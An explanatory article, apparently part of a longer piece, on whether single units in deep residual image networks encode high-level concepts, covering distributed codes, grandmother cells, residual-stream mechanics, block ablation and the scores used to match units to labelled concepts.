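# Can a single neuron encode a high-level concept in a deep residual network, and what follows for locating features?

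## Units, concepts and the three claims at issue

A deep residual network is an artificial neural network with many layers, in which each group of layers adds its output to its input. Such networks are a standard tool for classifying images. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit produces one number for a given input. In the late layers, some of these numbers rise when an image contains something a person would name, such as a face or a bed. Researchers disagree about what this shows. The network may store what it has learned about beds in that one unit, or the knowledge may be spread over hundreds of units and merely be easy to detect from the output of this one.

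Part of the disagreement is about what "encodes" means. "This neuron encodes beds" can mean that an observer can tell from its value whether a bed is in the picture, that it responds to beds and hardly anything else, or that later layers rely on it when they process beds. These claims need different evidence.

### From pixels to a deep unit

A unit multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. In most image networks that function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero:

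a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights and the bias, so nobody chooses in advance what a hidden unit will respond to.

In a simple three-layer network, units in layer one take pixels as input and respond to local features, such as an edge at some angle or a patch of green. Units in layer two take only the outputs of layer one and respond to combinations of them. A unit in layer three might then receive three numbers: x₁ for two dark spots side by side, x₂ for a horizontal bar, and x₃ for leafy texture. Suppose its weights are 1, 1 and −2, and its bias is −1.5. A portrait might give the values 2, 1 and 0, so the sum is 1.5 and the unit outputs 1.5. A hedge might give 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so the sum is −4 and the unit outputs zero. This unit is "high-level" only in the sense that it receives no pixels directly and its output can track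 something that no single edge or patch of colour indicates. Real layers output hundreds or thousands of numbers, and in a residual network these are added to a running sum that skip connections carry forward.

Image networks are mostly convolutional, meaning each layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. One set of weights therefore produces a grid of activations, called a channel. Researchers average the grid or take its maximum to get a single value per image, and in a convolutional network "unit" usually refers to this value. Some use the word more broadly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts any scalar function of the input as a unit, including a weighted mixture of many neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations. The broader sense is convenient, but it obscures the question in dispute, which is whether a network's own units have any advantage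 over mixtures of them.

A concept is a property of the input that people can label. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used a list of 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, each tied to an English word. Several can apply at once. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit might respond reliably to something that isn't on the list, and as Zhou and colleagues note, it would then score badly for interpretability, so a finding that a unit matches no concept holds only for the list used.

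### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent several things in a network is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many things. Here are four concepts coded both ways with four on-off units. The digits give the states of units A, B, C and D in that order.

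| Concept | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| face | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| bed | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| dog | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| car | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 |

In the local code, A is the face unit, so its value alone settles whether the picture shows a face. In the distributed code, A is on for faces and cars, and B is on for faces and beds, so an observer needs both to confirm a face. A still carries information about faces in the distributed code, even though it is not a face unit. If the four concepts appear equally often, one at a time, the chance of a face is one in four before anyone reads A, one in two when A is on, and zero when A is off. A researcher who finds a unit whose value goes up with faces therefore cannot tell from that finding alone which of the two codes the network has.

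Spreading concepts across units has two advantages. The first is capacity. Four on-off units can represent four concepts if each concept has its own unit, but six if each concept is a pattern with exactly two units on. According to course slides from the University of Toronto, using one neuron per entity is inefficient, and an efficient code would have each on-off neuron active half the time, as the units in the right-hand column are. Networks can also store more features than they have units by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The second advantage is generalisation. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If gorillas have a similar pattern over the same units, the same weight changes also raise the network's estimate that gorillas like onions.

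A distributed code can cause confusion when several things appear together. In the table, a picture of a face and a dog switches on all four units, and so does a picture of a bed and a car. Hinton and colleagues propose using separate modules for different roles, with a distributed code inside each. They describe such representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". For locating features, this means that a concept can be distributed over the units of one layer and still be absent from most of the network.

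### Informative, dedicated, used

Here, a unit is informative about a concept if its value lets an observer tell whether the concept is present. It is dedicated if it responds to that concept and little else. The network uses the unit if later computation depends on the unit's value for that concept. A unit can have some of these properties without the others, as three invented units show.

Suppose that 50 of 100 pictures contain faces, and that a unit is active on all 50, as well as on ten pictures of dogs and ten of clocks. An observer who answers "face" whenever the unit is active and "no face" otherwise gets 80 pictures right, where guessing would get about 50. The unit is therefore informative about faces, but it is not dedicated to them. If every weight leading out of the unit is also zero, the network does not use it, because nothing downstream can depend on it.

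Suppose that half of 1,000 pictures show beds, and a unit is active on exactly five of them, all showing four-poster beds with red curtains. The unit responds to nothing else, so it is fully dedicated. An observer who answers "bed" only when the unit is active gets 505 pictures right, five more than someone who always answers "no bed". Being informative is a matter of degree, and this unit carries almost no information about whether a picture shows a bed. If its outgoing weights are also zero, the network does not use it.

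The least obvious case is a unit that the network uses although it is neither informative nor dedicated. Let b be 1 for a bright picture and 0 for a dark one, and let f be 1 if there is a face and 0 if there isn't. Unit P has the value b + f, unit Q has the value b, and a later layer subtracts Q from P, which leaves f. If faces are as common in dark pictures as in bright ones, Q carries no information about faces, and it responds to any bright picture. But the network's face detection depends on Q, because if Q is held at zero, every bright picture without a face gives the value 1, the same as a face.

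Q matters for faces because of the later subtraction, and a later layer that read Q alone would get only brightness from it. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) similarly reports that, in real networks, whether a fixed group of units promotes or opposes a factor depends on both the group and the later computation that reads it. We cannot establish how a network uses a unit by studying the unit's responses alone, however many pictures we try.

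### Where the question comes from

Well before deep learning, neuroscientists were arguing about whether a single neuron can encode a high-level concept. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the idea to the late 1960s. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain has "gnostic" neurons, single cells that respond to complex things such as faces and hands. A couple of years later, Jerry Lettvin at MIT was telling his students a made-up story about a neurosurgeon who finds about 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother and removes them from a patient's brain. The patient remembers a red dress that walked around the house but cannot say who wore it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells, which is where the term comes from.

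The joke is a better argument than it looks because it includes both dedicated cells and an ablation (a removal) to show that the brain used them. It also has thousands of these cells, while the popular version has one. Gross points out that if many cells respond to the same grandmother, a person who lost one or two of them might still perceive her.

The British vision researcher Horace Barlow put forward a serious version of this idea in 1972, as a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces its five "dogmas". The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each matched to a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for. Barlow did not believe in one cell per percept. According to Gross, he called his cells "cardinal" because cardinals rank below the pope and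 there are more of them.

The best-known evidence came later, from electrodes implanted in eight epilepsy patients. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from 993 units, some of them single cells and some small clusters. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of a particular person, building, animal or object. One cell fired for all seven photographs that showed Jennifer Aniston by herself and stayed nearly silent for most other pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, so shared shapes or colours cannot explain its responses.

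These cells are clearly informative, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that they are dedicated. Eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals or objects. A half-hour test session also had room for only about 89 pictures, so if a cell responded to just one person or object, the session would be unlikely to include it. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and found 155 neurons that were selective for identity. Only 53 of them responded to a single person. The other 102 responded to several, and for 42 of those neurons the people looked alike, as measured by an artificial network trained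 on faces. About a third of the selective cells therefore appear dedicated, but they were tested on only 50 people.

### A face unit without labels

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) cited the grandmother neuron as the inspiration for an experiment at Google. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they tested whether an artificial network could develop a face detector without labels showing which images contained faces. They built a nine-layer autoencoder, a network that learns by trying to reconstruct its own input, with a billion connections. They trained it on ten million frames from YouTube videos for three days on 1,000 machines. They then measured how well each neuron separated faces from other images in a test set of 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces, using the best of 20 thresholds for each neuron.

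The best neuron detected faces with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The best neuron in the same network before training reached 67.0%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters, which were patches from the training images, reached 74.0%. When the team removed every training image in which a standard detector found a face and retrained the network, the best neuron reached only 72.5%. This is the most telling comparison, because it shows that the original neuron's accuracy depended on the faces in the data and not on the architecture alone. The network also had neurons for cat faces and human bodies, with accuracies of about 75% and 77% against the same baseline of 64.8%.

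That is good evidence for an informative unit, though weaker than the experiment's fame might suggest. The neuron misclassified nearly one image in five, and the team chose the neuron and its threshold on the same images they used for scoring, which slightly inflates its accuracy (the linear filters had the same advantage). The unit still responded when the team shifted, scaled or turned a small set of faces, so it was detecting more than a fixed template. The distractors were random objects, so the test also bears somewhat on dedication, but it does not bear on use, because Le and colleagues never removed the face unit to measure the effect on the network. Their network was neither convolutional nor residual, so it is only a precedent for the residual case.

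### Meaningful parts or arbitrary coordinates

There are two views of findings like this one. The first view is that single units are meaningful parts of the network. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) argues that many interpretable units emerge during training, with or without labels, and that observing and manipulating them can show how a classifier breaks a scene down into visual concepts.

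The opposing view treats a unit as an arbitrary coordinate. A layer with n units assigns each image a point in n-dimensional space, with the units as axes. Choosing different axes doesn't move the point. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this view in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the images x that maximise ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, the value of unit i, where φ(x) is the list of the layer's activations on x. They then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, which gives a random weighted mixture of all the units. In both cases the top images seemed to belong together, first on handwritten digits and then on photographs with AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They concluded that the space as a whole, rather than any single unit, carries the meaning.

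Their evidence came from looking at rows of images, and people easily find a theme in any dozen pictures. Zhou and colleagues instead counted matches between axes and labelled concepts. They reasoned that if most directions are interpretable, rotating the axes at random should not reduce the number of matches. They found that a rotation could destroy the matches, even though it preserves everything a classifier could read from the layer. The axes that training produces are therefore special, at least with respect to human vocabulary, which is strong evidence against the idea that units are arbitrary.

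This does not mean that each concept has its own unit. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) finds that in vision models content and style occupy separable sets of directions, even though the same neurons carry both, so a search among single units would miss this division. A good match with a concept also does not show that a unit does anything. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) starts from the finding that units match concepts better than random directions do, then separately examines how much each unit contributes to the network's accuracy.

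## How a residual network carries a unit's value through its depth

In a residual network, part of a unit's value usually comes straight from the unit with the same number in the previous block. A face unit in block 14 may therefore hold a value that block 9 computed. Finding where a residual network represents faces requires knowing whether block 14 computed that value or an earlier block did.

### One channel through one block

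*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the residual design to solve a training problem. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). It also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting could not be the cause. In principle, the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and used the extra layers to pass their input on unchanged, but training did not find that solution. Adding each block's input to its output made it easy for a block to leave its input unchanged, and the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

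For one channel i, at one position in the image, the rule is:

xᵢ(next) = ReLU(xᵢ + Fᵢ(x))

Here xᵢ is the value of channel i as it enters the block, and the skip path carries it unchanged. F is the block's own computation, a stack of two or three convolutional layers, and Fᵢ(x) is the amount it adds to channel i. That amount can depend on every channel, so the x in brackets has no subscript. But the skip path copies channel i only to channel i, so we can speak of "the same channel" at different depths.

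Suppose xᵢ is 2.0. If the block adds 0, the channel's output is 2.0, and if it adds −0.8, the output is 1.2. If it adds −2.0 or less, the ReLU outputs zero and the channel loses the old value. A block can therefore erase a value only by subtracting at least that much. He et al. report that trained blocks generally add small amounts, which suggests that much of a block's input passes through it.

At a few points, the skip path does not copy channels one to one. ResNet-50, a common 50-layer version, has four stages, whose blocks output 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Where the number changes, the skip path applies a small convolution, so each new channel is a weighted mixture of the old ones. Channel 60 at the end of one stage therefore has no special relation to channel 60 at the start of the next.

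A few months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved the ReLU and the normalisation from the end of the block to its start. In this "pre-activation" form, nothing acts on the sum after the addition:

xᵢ(next) = xᵢ + Fᵢ(ReLU(norm(x)))

In the new form, a channel's value at any depth within a stage is exactly its earlier value plus everything the blocks in between have added. In the original form, this is true only if no sum falls below zero, because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The team found that training mostly keeps the sums positive in networks of up to 164 layers, but that the ReLU cuts them off more often in networks of 1,000 layers. On the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, the new form reduced the error of a 1,001-layer network from 7.61% to 4.92%, but reduced the error of a 110-layer network only from 6.61% to 6.37%.

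The difference determines whether a single unit's negative value is carried forward. If a block in the original form pushes a channel to −3, the next block receives zero, just as it would for −0.1, and the original value is lost to all later blocks. In the pre-activation form the −3 stays in the sum, so a later block that adds 5 brings the channel up to 2.

### Units on the stream and units inside a block

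Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. A unit can be a channel of the stream or a channel inside a block. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the stream has 2,048 channels, but each block narrows them to 512, works on those, and widens the result before adding it to the stream. The skip path bypasses these 512 inner channels. Each block computes their values afresh, and only the next layer of the same block takes them as direct input. A bed unit inside a block is therefore better evidence about where some computation takes place than a bed unit on the stream.

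In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, a student project at Berkeley, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) followed channels of ResNet-50 from block to block by collecting the nine ImageNet pictures that activated each channel most. For channel 1660 in the last stage, one of the nine pictures showed a tandem bicycle after the first block, six did after the second and all nine did after the third. The second block's contribution to this channel, measured before the addition, responded to bicycles with two seats, and the third block's contribution responded to spokes. The tandem unit at the end of the network is therefore a sum of several detectors computed at different depths.

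They chose that channel because it was striking. Of four channels they picked at random in the same stage, one went from seven of nine pictures showing men in suits to all nine, while another, which responded to mosaic patterns, hardly changed. Nine pictures per channel is little evidence, but it shows that a channel can keep its theme through a stage while becoming more selective.

A channel can also stay at zero near the input and still matter in deeper layers. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, found 13 channels near the input of a 34-layer residual network that stayed at zero for every validation image. The same network without skip connections had two such channels. Adding random noise to all 13 raised the residual network's classification loss by about 1.27, while adding noise to the other network's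 two made practically no difference. They suspect that some channels are used for features unlike those of the first layer. If so, a unit that appears dead at one depth can be in use in deeper layers, and noise does harm because the skip path carries it to them.

### Why single coordinates are special

The previous section described an argument over whether units are meaningful parts of a network or arbitrary axes. Part of the answer depends on the architecture. Imagine a stream that blocks only write to and read from by way of weight matrices, with no ReLU or normalisation acting on the stream itself. Now rotate it, so that the list of values x becomes Qx, where Q is a rotation matrix. If every block that writes to the stream applies Q to its output, and every block that reads with weights A uses AQᵀ instead, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, then each reader gets

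(AQᵀ)(Qx) = Ax

which is what it got before. The network gives the same answer for every image, although channel 7 now holds a mixture of all the old channels. In such a network nothing about the function itself would favour one set of axes over another.

A ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, it turns two channels with the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotated network computes something different. In the original residual block, a ReLU acts on the stream after every addition. In the pre-activation form, the stream is a plain sum, but each block begins by applying a ReLU to its individual channels, so the choice of axes still matters.

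Batch normalisation, which residual networks apply throughout, also treats each channel separately, shifting and scaling it according to its own average and spread over a batch of training images. This gives individual channels a special role in training, though a weaker one than ReLU gives them. After training, the shifts and scales are constants, and an engineer can fold them into the neighbouring weights where no ReLU comes in between.

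None of this guarantees that training will align concepts that people have words for with those axes. The rotation test from the previous section is the evidence that it does so to some extent. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, ran the test on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. After a random rotation, the axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. When they rotated the axes gradually towards the random position, the count fell as the rotation grew.

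Later layers could undo the rotation by first applying its inverse, but Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the rotated representation directly. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy was 50.3% before retraining and rose to 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on this network and ten times on one trained on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts dropped in both.

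About a fifth of the original count remained after the first rotation, so random mixtures of units do sometimes match a concept. Their top images can also be persuasive. One rotated direction seemed to pick out heads very consistently, but it matched heads less well over the whole dataset than the best single unit did. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues, who judged by top images, saw no difference between units and random directions.

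AlexNet has no skip connections, and batch normalisation is another reason to be careful about extending its result to residual networks. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, its accuracy hardly changed (50.5% against 50.0%), but far fewer concepts matched its units. They guess that normalisation evens out the channels and so lets the axes rotate easily during training. Normalising each channel separately may therefore make individual channels less interpretable. Yet a 152-layer residual network, with batch normalisation after every convolution, had more distinct concepts in its last convolutional layer than any of the three other architectures compared. That layer was also much wider than AlexNet's, and Zhou and colleagues found that VGG, an older design without skip connections, had the most distinct concepts relative to its number of units. Single coordinates clearly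 have some meaning in residual networks, but the 80% figure was measured only on AlexNet.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a residual stream, but it is much closer to the imaginary one above. Their blocks read from the stream through weight matrices and add to it with no ReLU afterwards. Normalisation rescales all the coordinates by a common factor, and its other steps either constrain rotation only slightly or can be absorbed into the next weights. So almost nothing in the architecture favours aligning a concept with one coordinate of the stream, although training methods that scale each coordinate's updates separately may still make some coordinates unusual. Neurons in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers inside the blocks are different because each passes separately through a nonlinear function, like the inner channels of a convolutional block. A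 "concept neuron" in a language model is therefore usually an MLP neuron, while in a convolutional residual network it can equally be a channel on the stream.

### Carried or computed

For example, a network might have four blocks and a channel that starts at zero. Block 2 adds 2.0 to the channel when it detects a bed. The other blocks add small amounts unrelated to beds.

| Block | Adds (bed) | Channel afterwards (bed) | Adds (no bed) | Channel afterwards (no bed) |
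|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a network's activations. Here, the probe predicts "bed" if the channel is above 1. It fails after block 1 and is right every time after blocks 2, 3 and 4. A researcher who tested only the output of block 4 would find a perfect bed unit there, even though the network computed the concept in block 2 and block 4 only carried it forward.

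A better test is to apply the probe to what each block adds instead of to the total. In the table, the additions in blocks 1, 3 and 4 are the same with and without a bed, so only block 2 would pass. Even then, "computed at block 2" has a limited meaning, because block 2 may have combined pillows and headboards that earlier blocks had detected in other channels, and a probe with access to all the channels might have found beds at block 1.

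Channels in trained networks vary in how much of their old value they keep. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, generated two images for each channel of an 18-layer network. One strongly activates the value arriving by the skip path, and the other strongly activates the block's own contribution. He then divided the channel's final response to the first image by its response to the second. A high ratio means the channel mostly carries its old value, a low ratio means the block overwrites it, and a ratio near 1 means the two are mixed. Blocks that change the number of channels mostly overwrote the old values. Most other blocks had channels of all three kinds, and the channels that mostly carried their old value had smaller weights in the block, as expected if the block adds little to them.

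The last block was an exception, with every channel's ratio in the lowest band, below 0.25. These low ratios suggest that the network computes its late units' values in that block. But the images also suggested that the incoming and added features had become much alike by then, so the block may instead be strengthening features already present. How a block erases an old value is also unclear. In one of three blocks, the contribution tended to fall as the incoming value rose, as erasure would require, but Longon did not find this pattern in the other two.

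*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) describes channels where the skip path carries a detector for a small version of a pattern and the block adds a detector for a larger version, so their sum responds to the pattern at either size. In one block, 46 channels, about 18% of the total, met the paper's criteria. Replacing these channels' values with their averages reduced accuracy on enlarged images, relative to accuracy on normal ones, more than doing the same to randomly chosen channels. The effect was small, and the criteria rest on artificial images. If this account is right, no single block computed the finished detector, since its responses to the two sizes have different origins.

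### What happens when a block goes missing

If a block only adds to a running sum, deleting it should leave the rest of the sum in place. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested this after writing the sum out in full. For two blocks, f₁ and f₂, with input y₀, the output is:

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

A signal can go around both blocks, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. Each added block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. With 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. The paths are routes through the wiring rather than separate computations, because f₂ receives the sum of y₀ and f₁(y₀) and, as a nonlinear function, does not process the two terms independently.

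They then deleted blocks from a trained 110-layer network with 54 blocks, without retraining it, and left the skip paths intact. On CIFAR-10, removing any one block made no noticeable difference, except that removing a block that changes the number of channels did modest damage. In a 15-layer VGG network, removing any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. The residual network's error rose smoothly as they removed more blocks, reaching around 20% with ten removed. Swapping blocks also reduced its accuracy gradually. Single deletions from a 200-layer network gave similar results on ImageNet.

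For the bed channel above, this means that deleting block 3 would leave the value from block 2 almost unchanged, and later layers could still read it. Deleting block 2 ought to remove the bed signal from the channel. A block could compute something important even if deleting it barely changes overall accuracy, because it might be essential for only a few kinds of picture, and later blocks may partly compensate for its loss. The networks tested were also very deep, so each block did a small share of the computation. An 18-layer network has only eight blocks, and there is no reason to expect it to tolerate deletions equally well.

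Veit and colleagues also measured which paths contribute most to the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights during training. The gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through. In the 110-layer network, most of it came from paths only 10 to 34 layers long.

### Simple features travel, complex ones build up

Some concepts need more of the network's depth than others. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied this in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They extracted 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer, about five times as many as the layer has neurons. Each feature is a direction that mixes units, so the results concern single units only indirectly. They then scored how complex each feature is:

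complexity = 1 − (average, over layers, of the information a linear probe recovers about the feature)

A feature gets a low complexity score if probes can read it from the early layers onwards, and a high one if it becomes readable only at the end. The simple features included colours such as those of grass and sky, lines and, more surprisingly, watermarks. Ears, whiskers and insect legs were complex.

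Fel and colleagues studied how the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features reach the end of the network. At each block, they measured how similarly the final feature and two sets of activations, those on the skip path and those the block adds, arrange the same images. For simple features, the skip path already carried nearly all the information after the third block, and later blocks passed it on with little change, which they call teleporting. For complex features, the similarity grew gradually in both sets of activations.

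The finding about simple features is close to true by definition. A feature counts as simple because probes can read it early and keep reading it, so something must be carrying it forward, and the skip path is the obvious candidate. The finding that complex features took shape over many blocks is more informative, because a feature could also have scored as complex by appearing all at once in the last block, much as the bed signal appeared all at once in block 2 of the example. This gradual formation makes it less plausible that a feature for an ear originates in a single place than that a feature for a patch of sky does.

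The same study found that the network's decisions relied more on simple features than on complex ones, and that this preference arose during training. After the first pass through the training images, important features were no simpler than the rest. By the last pass, they were simpler, and the most important 1% had gradually become readable from earlier layers. So the features that most influence the final decision also tend to be nearly complete before they reach the last layers.

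## How to measure what one unit tells about a concept

The bed channel in the four-block example perfectly separated pictures with beds from pictures without them. Real units separate pictures less cleanly, so researchers need a score for how closely a unit tracks a concept. They use several different scores, and the same unit can look nearly perfect on one and poor on another.

A unit "fires" when its activation exceeds some threshold. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show a bed, and a unit fires on 95 of those 100 and on 198 of the other 9,900. It then fires on 95% of the photographs with a bed and on 2% of the rest.

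### Scores for telling pictures apart

One common score is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of bed pictures above the threshold against the share of other pictures above it, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it is the probability that a random bed picture gives a higher activation (a₁) than a random picture without a bed (a₀), with ties counting half:

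AUC = P(a₁ > a₀) + ½ P(a₁ = a₀)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a unit that is either on or off, the AUC is the average of how often it fires when there is a bed and how often it stays off when there isn't. Here that gives (0.95 + 0.98)/2 = 0.965.

The AUC does not depend on how rare beds are. Only 95 of the 293 pictures on which the unit fires show a bed, so its precision (the share of firings that are correct) is about 0.32. An observer who answered "bed" when the unit fired and "no bed" otherwise would be right 98% of the time, less often than one who always answered "no bed" (99%).

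Average precision takes rarity into account. As the threshold falls, the unit finds more of the bed pictures, and the score averages the precision over these steps:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

Here Rₙ is the recall at the nth threshold, meaning the share of bed pictures above it, and Pₙ is the precision at that threshold. Our unit scores 0.31. The chance level for average precision is the frequency of the concept, so 0.31 is far above chance for a concept in 1% of pictures but below chance for one in half of them. Neither score detects a unit that signals a concept with intermediate activations. If beds always give 5, kitchens 2 and gardens 9, the activation identifies beds exactly, yet the AUC could be 0.5.

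Mutual information does detect such a unit. It measures how much knowing the activation A reduces uncertainty about the concept C:

I(A; C) = H(C) − H(C | A)

Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. For a concept with frequency p, H(C) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.081 bits when p is 0.01. Once we know whether the unit fired, 0.033 bits remain, so the unit supplies 0.048 bits, or about 59% of the total. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the 293 pictures on which it fired. Mutual information does not describe the form of the relationship. A unit that stops firing for beds can supply as much information as one that fires for them. A later layer, which starts from weighted sums, may also be unable to extract information that a statistician can.

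### Scores for preference and place

The class selectivity index compares averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

selectivity = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)

m_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most, and m_rest is its mean for all other classes. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). On the pre-activation residual stream, where channels can be negative, it loses this meaning.

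Because the selectivity index uses average activations, it can misjudge how well a unit separates classes. A unit that fires on a single picture of a bed and nothing else scores 1, the maximum, while one that gives 0.9 for every bed and 0.8 for everything else scores 0.06, even though it separates beds perfectly. The index also misses units with a little information about many classes, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. They found that batch normalisation made the channels of a small convolutional network less selective by this index but raised their mutual information with the classes. Either score alone would therefore mislead someone about whether normalisation makes units more informative.

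In a convolutional network, a unit also has a map of activations over image positions, so researchers can check whether it responds in the right place. Bau and colleagues used intersection over union, or IoU, in Network Dissection:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Intersection over union (IoU) is |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, where M is the set of positions where the unit's map exceeds a threshold and L is the set that people labelled with the concept. The numerator and denominator are each summed over all the images before dividing. A unit that fires on bedside lamps might have a high AUC for beds but a low IoU, because its map would overlap little with the beds themselves. Bau and colleagues set the threshold so that only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations exceed it, and called the unit a detector if its IoU was above 0.04.

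The fixed threshold limits how high a unit can score, so that bar is less lenient than it sounds. If beds cover 5% of all positions, a unit that is active at 0.5% of all positions cannot score above 0.1, even if every one of those is on a bed. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* describes a unit in VGG-16 that has an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes, with the threshold at the top 1% of activations. But when the researchers used the unit's peak activation to tell ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes, they got 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on pictures with and without airplanes, where chance is 50%).

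The bed unit's scores also change with how often beds appear in the pictures. In the table, only this frequency differs, while the unit's two firing rates stay at 95% and 2%. For simplicity, IoU here counts whole pictures instead of positions.

| Score | Beds in 1% of pictures | Beds in 50% of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.98 |
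| Average precision | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Share of the concept's entropy | 59% | 79% |
| IoU | 0.32 | 0.93 |

So whether this unit is "near-perfect" depends on the measure and, for four of the six, on how many beds the researcher put in the test set. The unit is clearly informative about beds in both columns, but in the left-hand column most of what activates it is something else, so calling it a bed unit would be misleading.

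### Whether a score can detect a wrong label

A unit that responds to all pets will also respond to dogs. A good score for matching labels to units should still be higher for "pet" than for "dog", which is too narrow, or "animal", which is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses two sanity checks to test for this. One narrows a concept by removing half of its labels at random, and the other broadens it by adding random pictures until the concept is twice as common. If the original label was right, the score should fall both times.

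Suppose we delete half of the bed labels. The unit still fires on 95% of the pictures that remain labelled, and its firing rate on the rest rises only from 2% to about 2.5%, so the AUC falls only from 0.965 to 0.963, but the IoU halves from 0.32 to 0.16. If we instead label 100 random pictures as beds, precision rises slightly, from 0.324 to 0.331, because the unit fires on about two of them, while the IoU falls to 0.24.

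The study ran both checks on 18 measures, using units from vision and language models. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units. The study defines several measures with the concept predicting the unit, but the names here follow the usual convention, in which the unit predicts the concept. AUC fell for only 53% of real units when labels were missing. Precision did not fall for any unit when there were extra labels, which is a serious problem for the popular method of looking only at a unit's top pictures. IoU and the plain correlation between activation and label passed both checks. Average precision passed on real units but narrowly failed on idealised ones.

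A further experiment used units whose function is known, such as the output units for each class, and tested how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for AUC and 0.69 for average precision. A good measure must pass both checks, but one that passes could still be poor in other ways.

AUC can still measure whether a unit is informative, since a unit that responds to pets does help an observer find dogs. But a high AUC for "dog" is not evidence that the unit is dedicated to dogs.

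### Object detectors with many false alarms

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that networks trained only to recognise scenes had developed units that detect objects. They asked people to look at the 60 pictures that activated each unit most, and counted the unit as a detector if more than 75% showed the same thing. This measures precision at a very high activation threshold, but not how many pictures of the object the unit missed.

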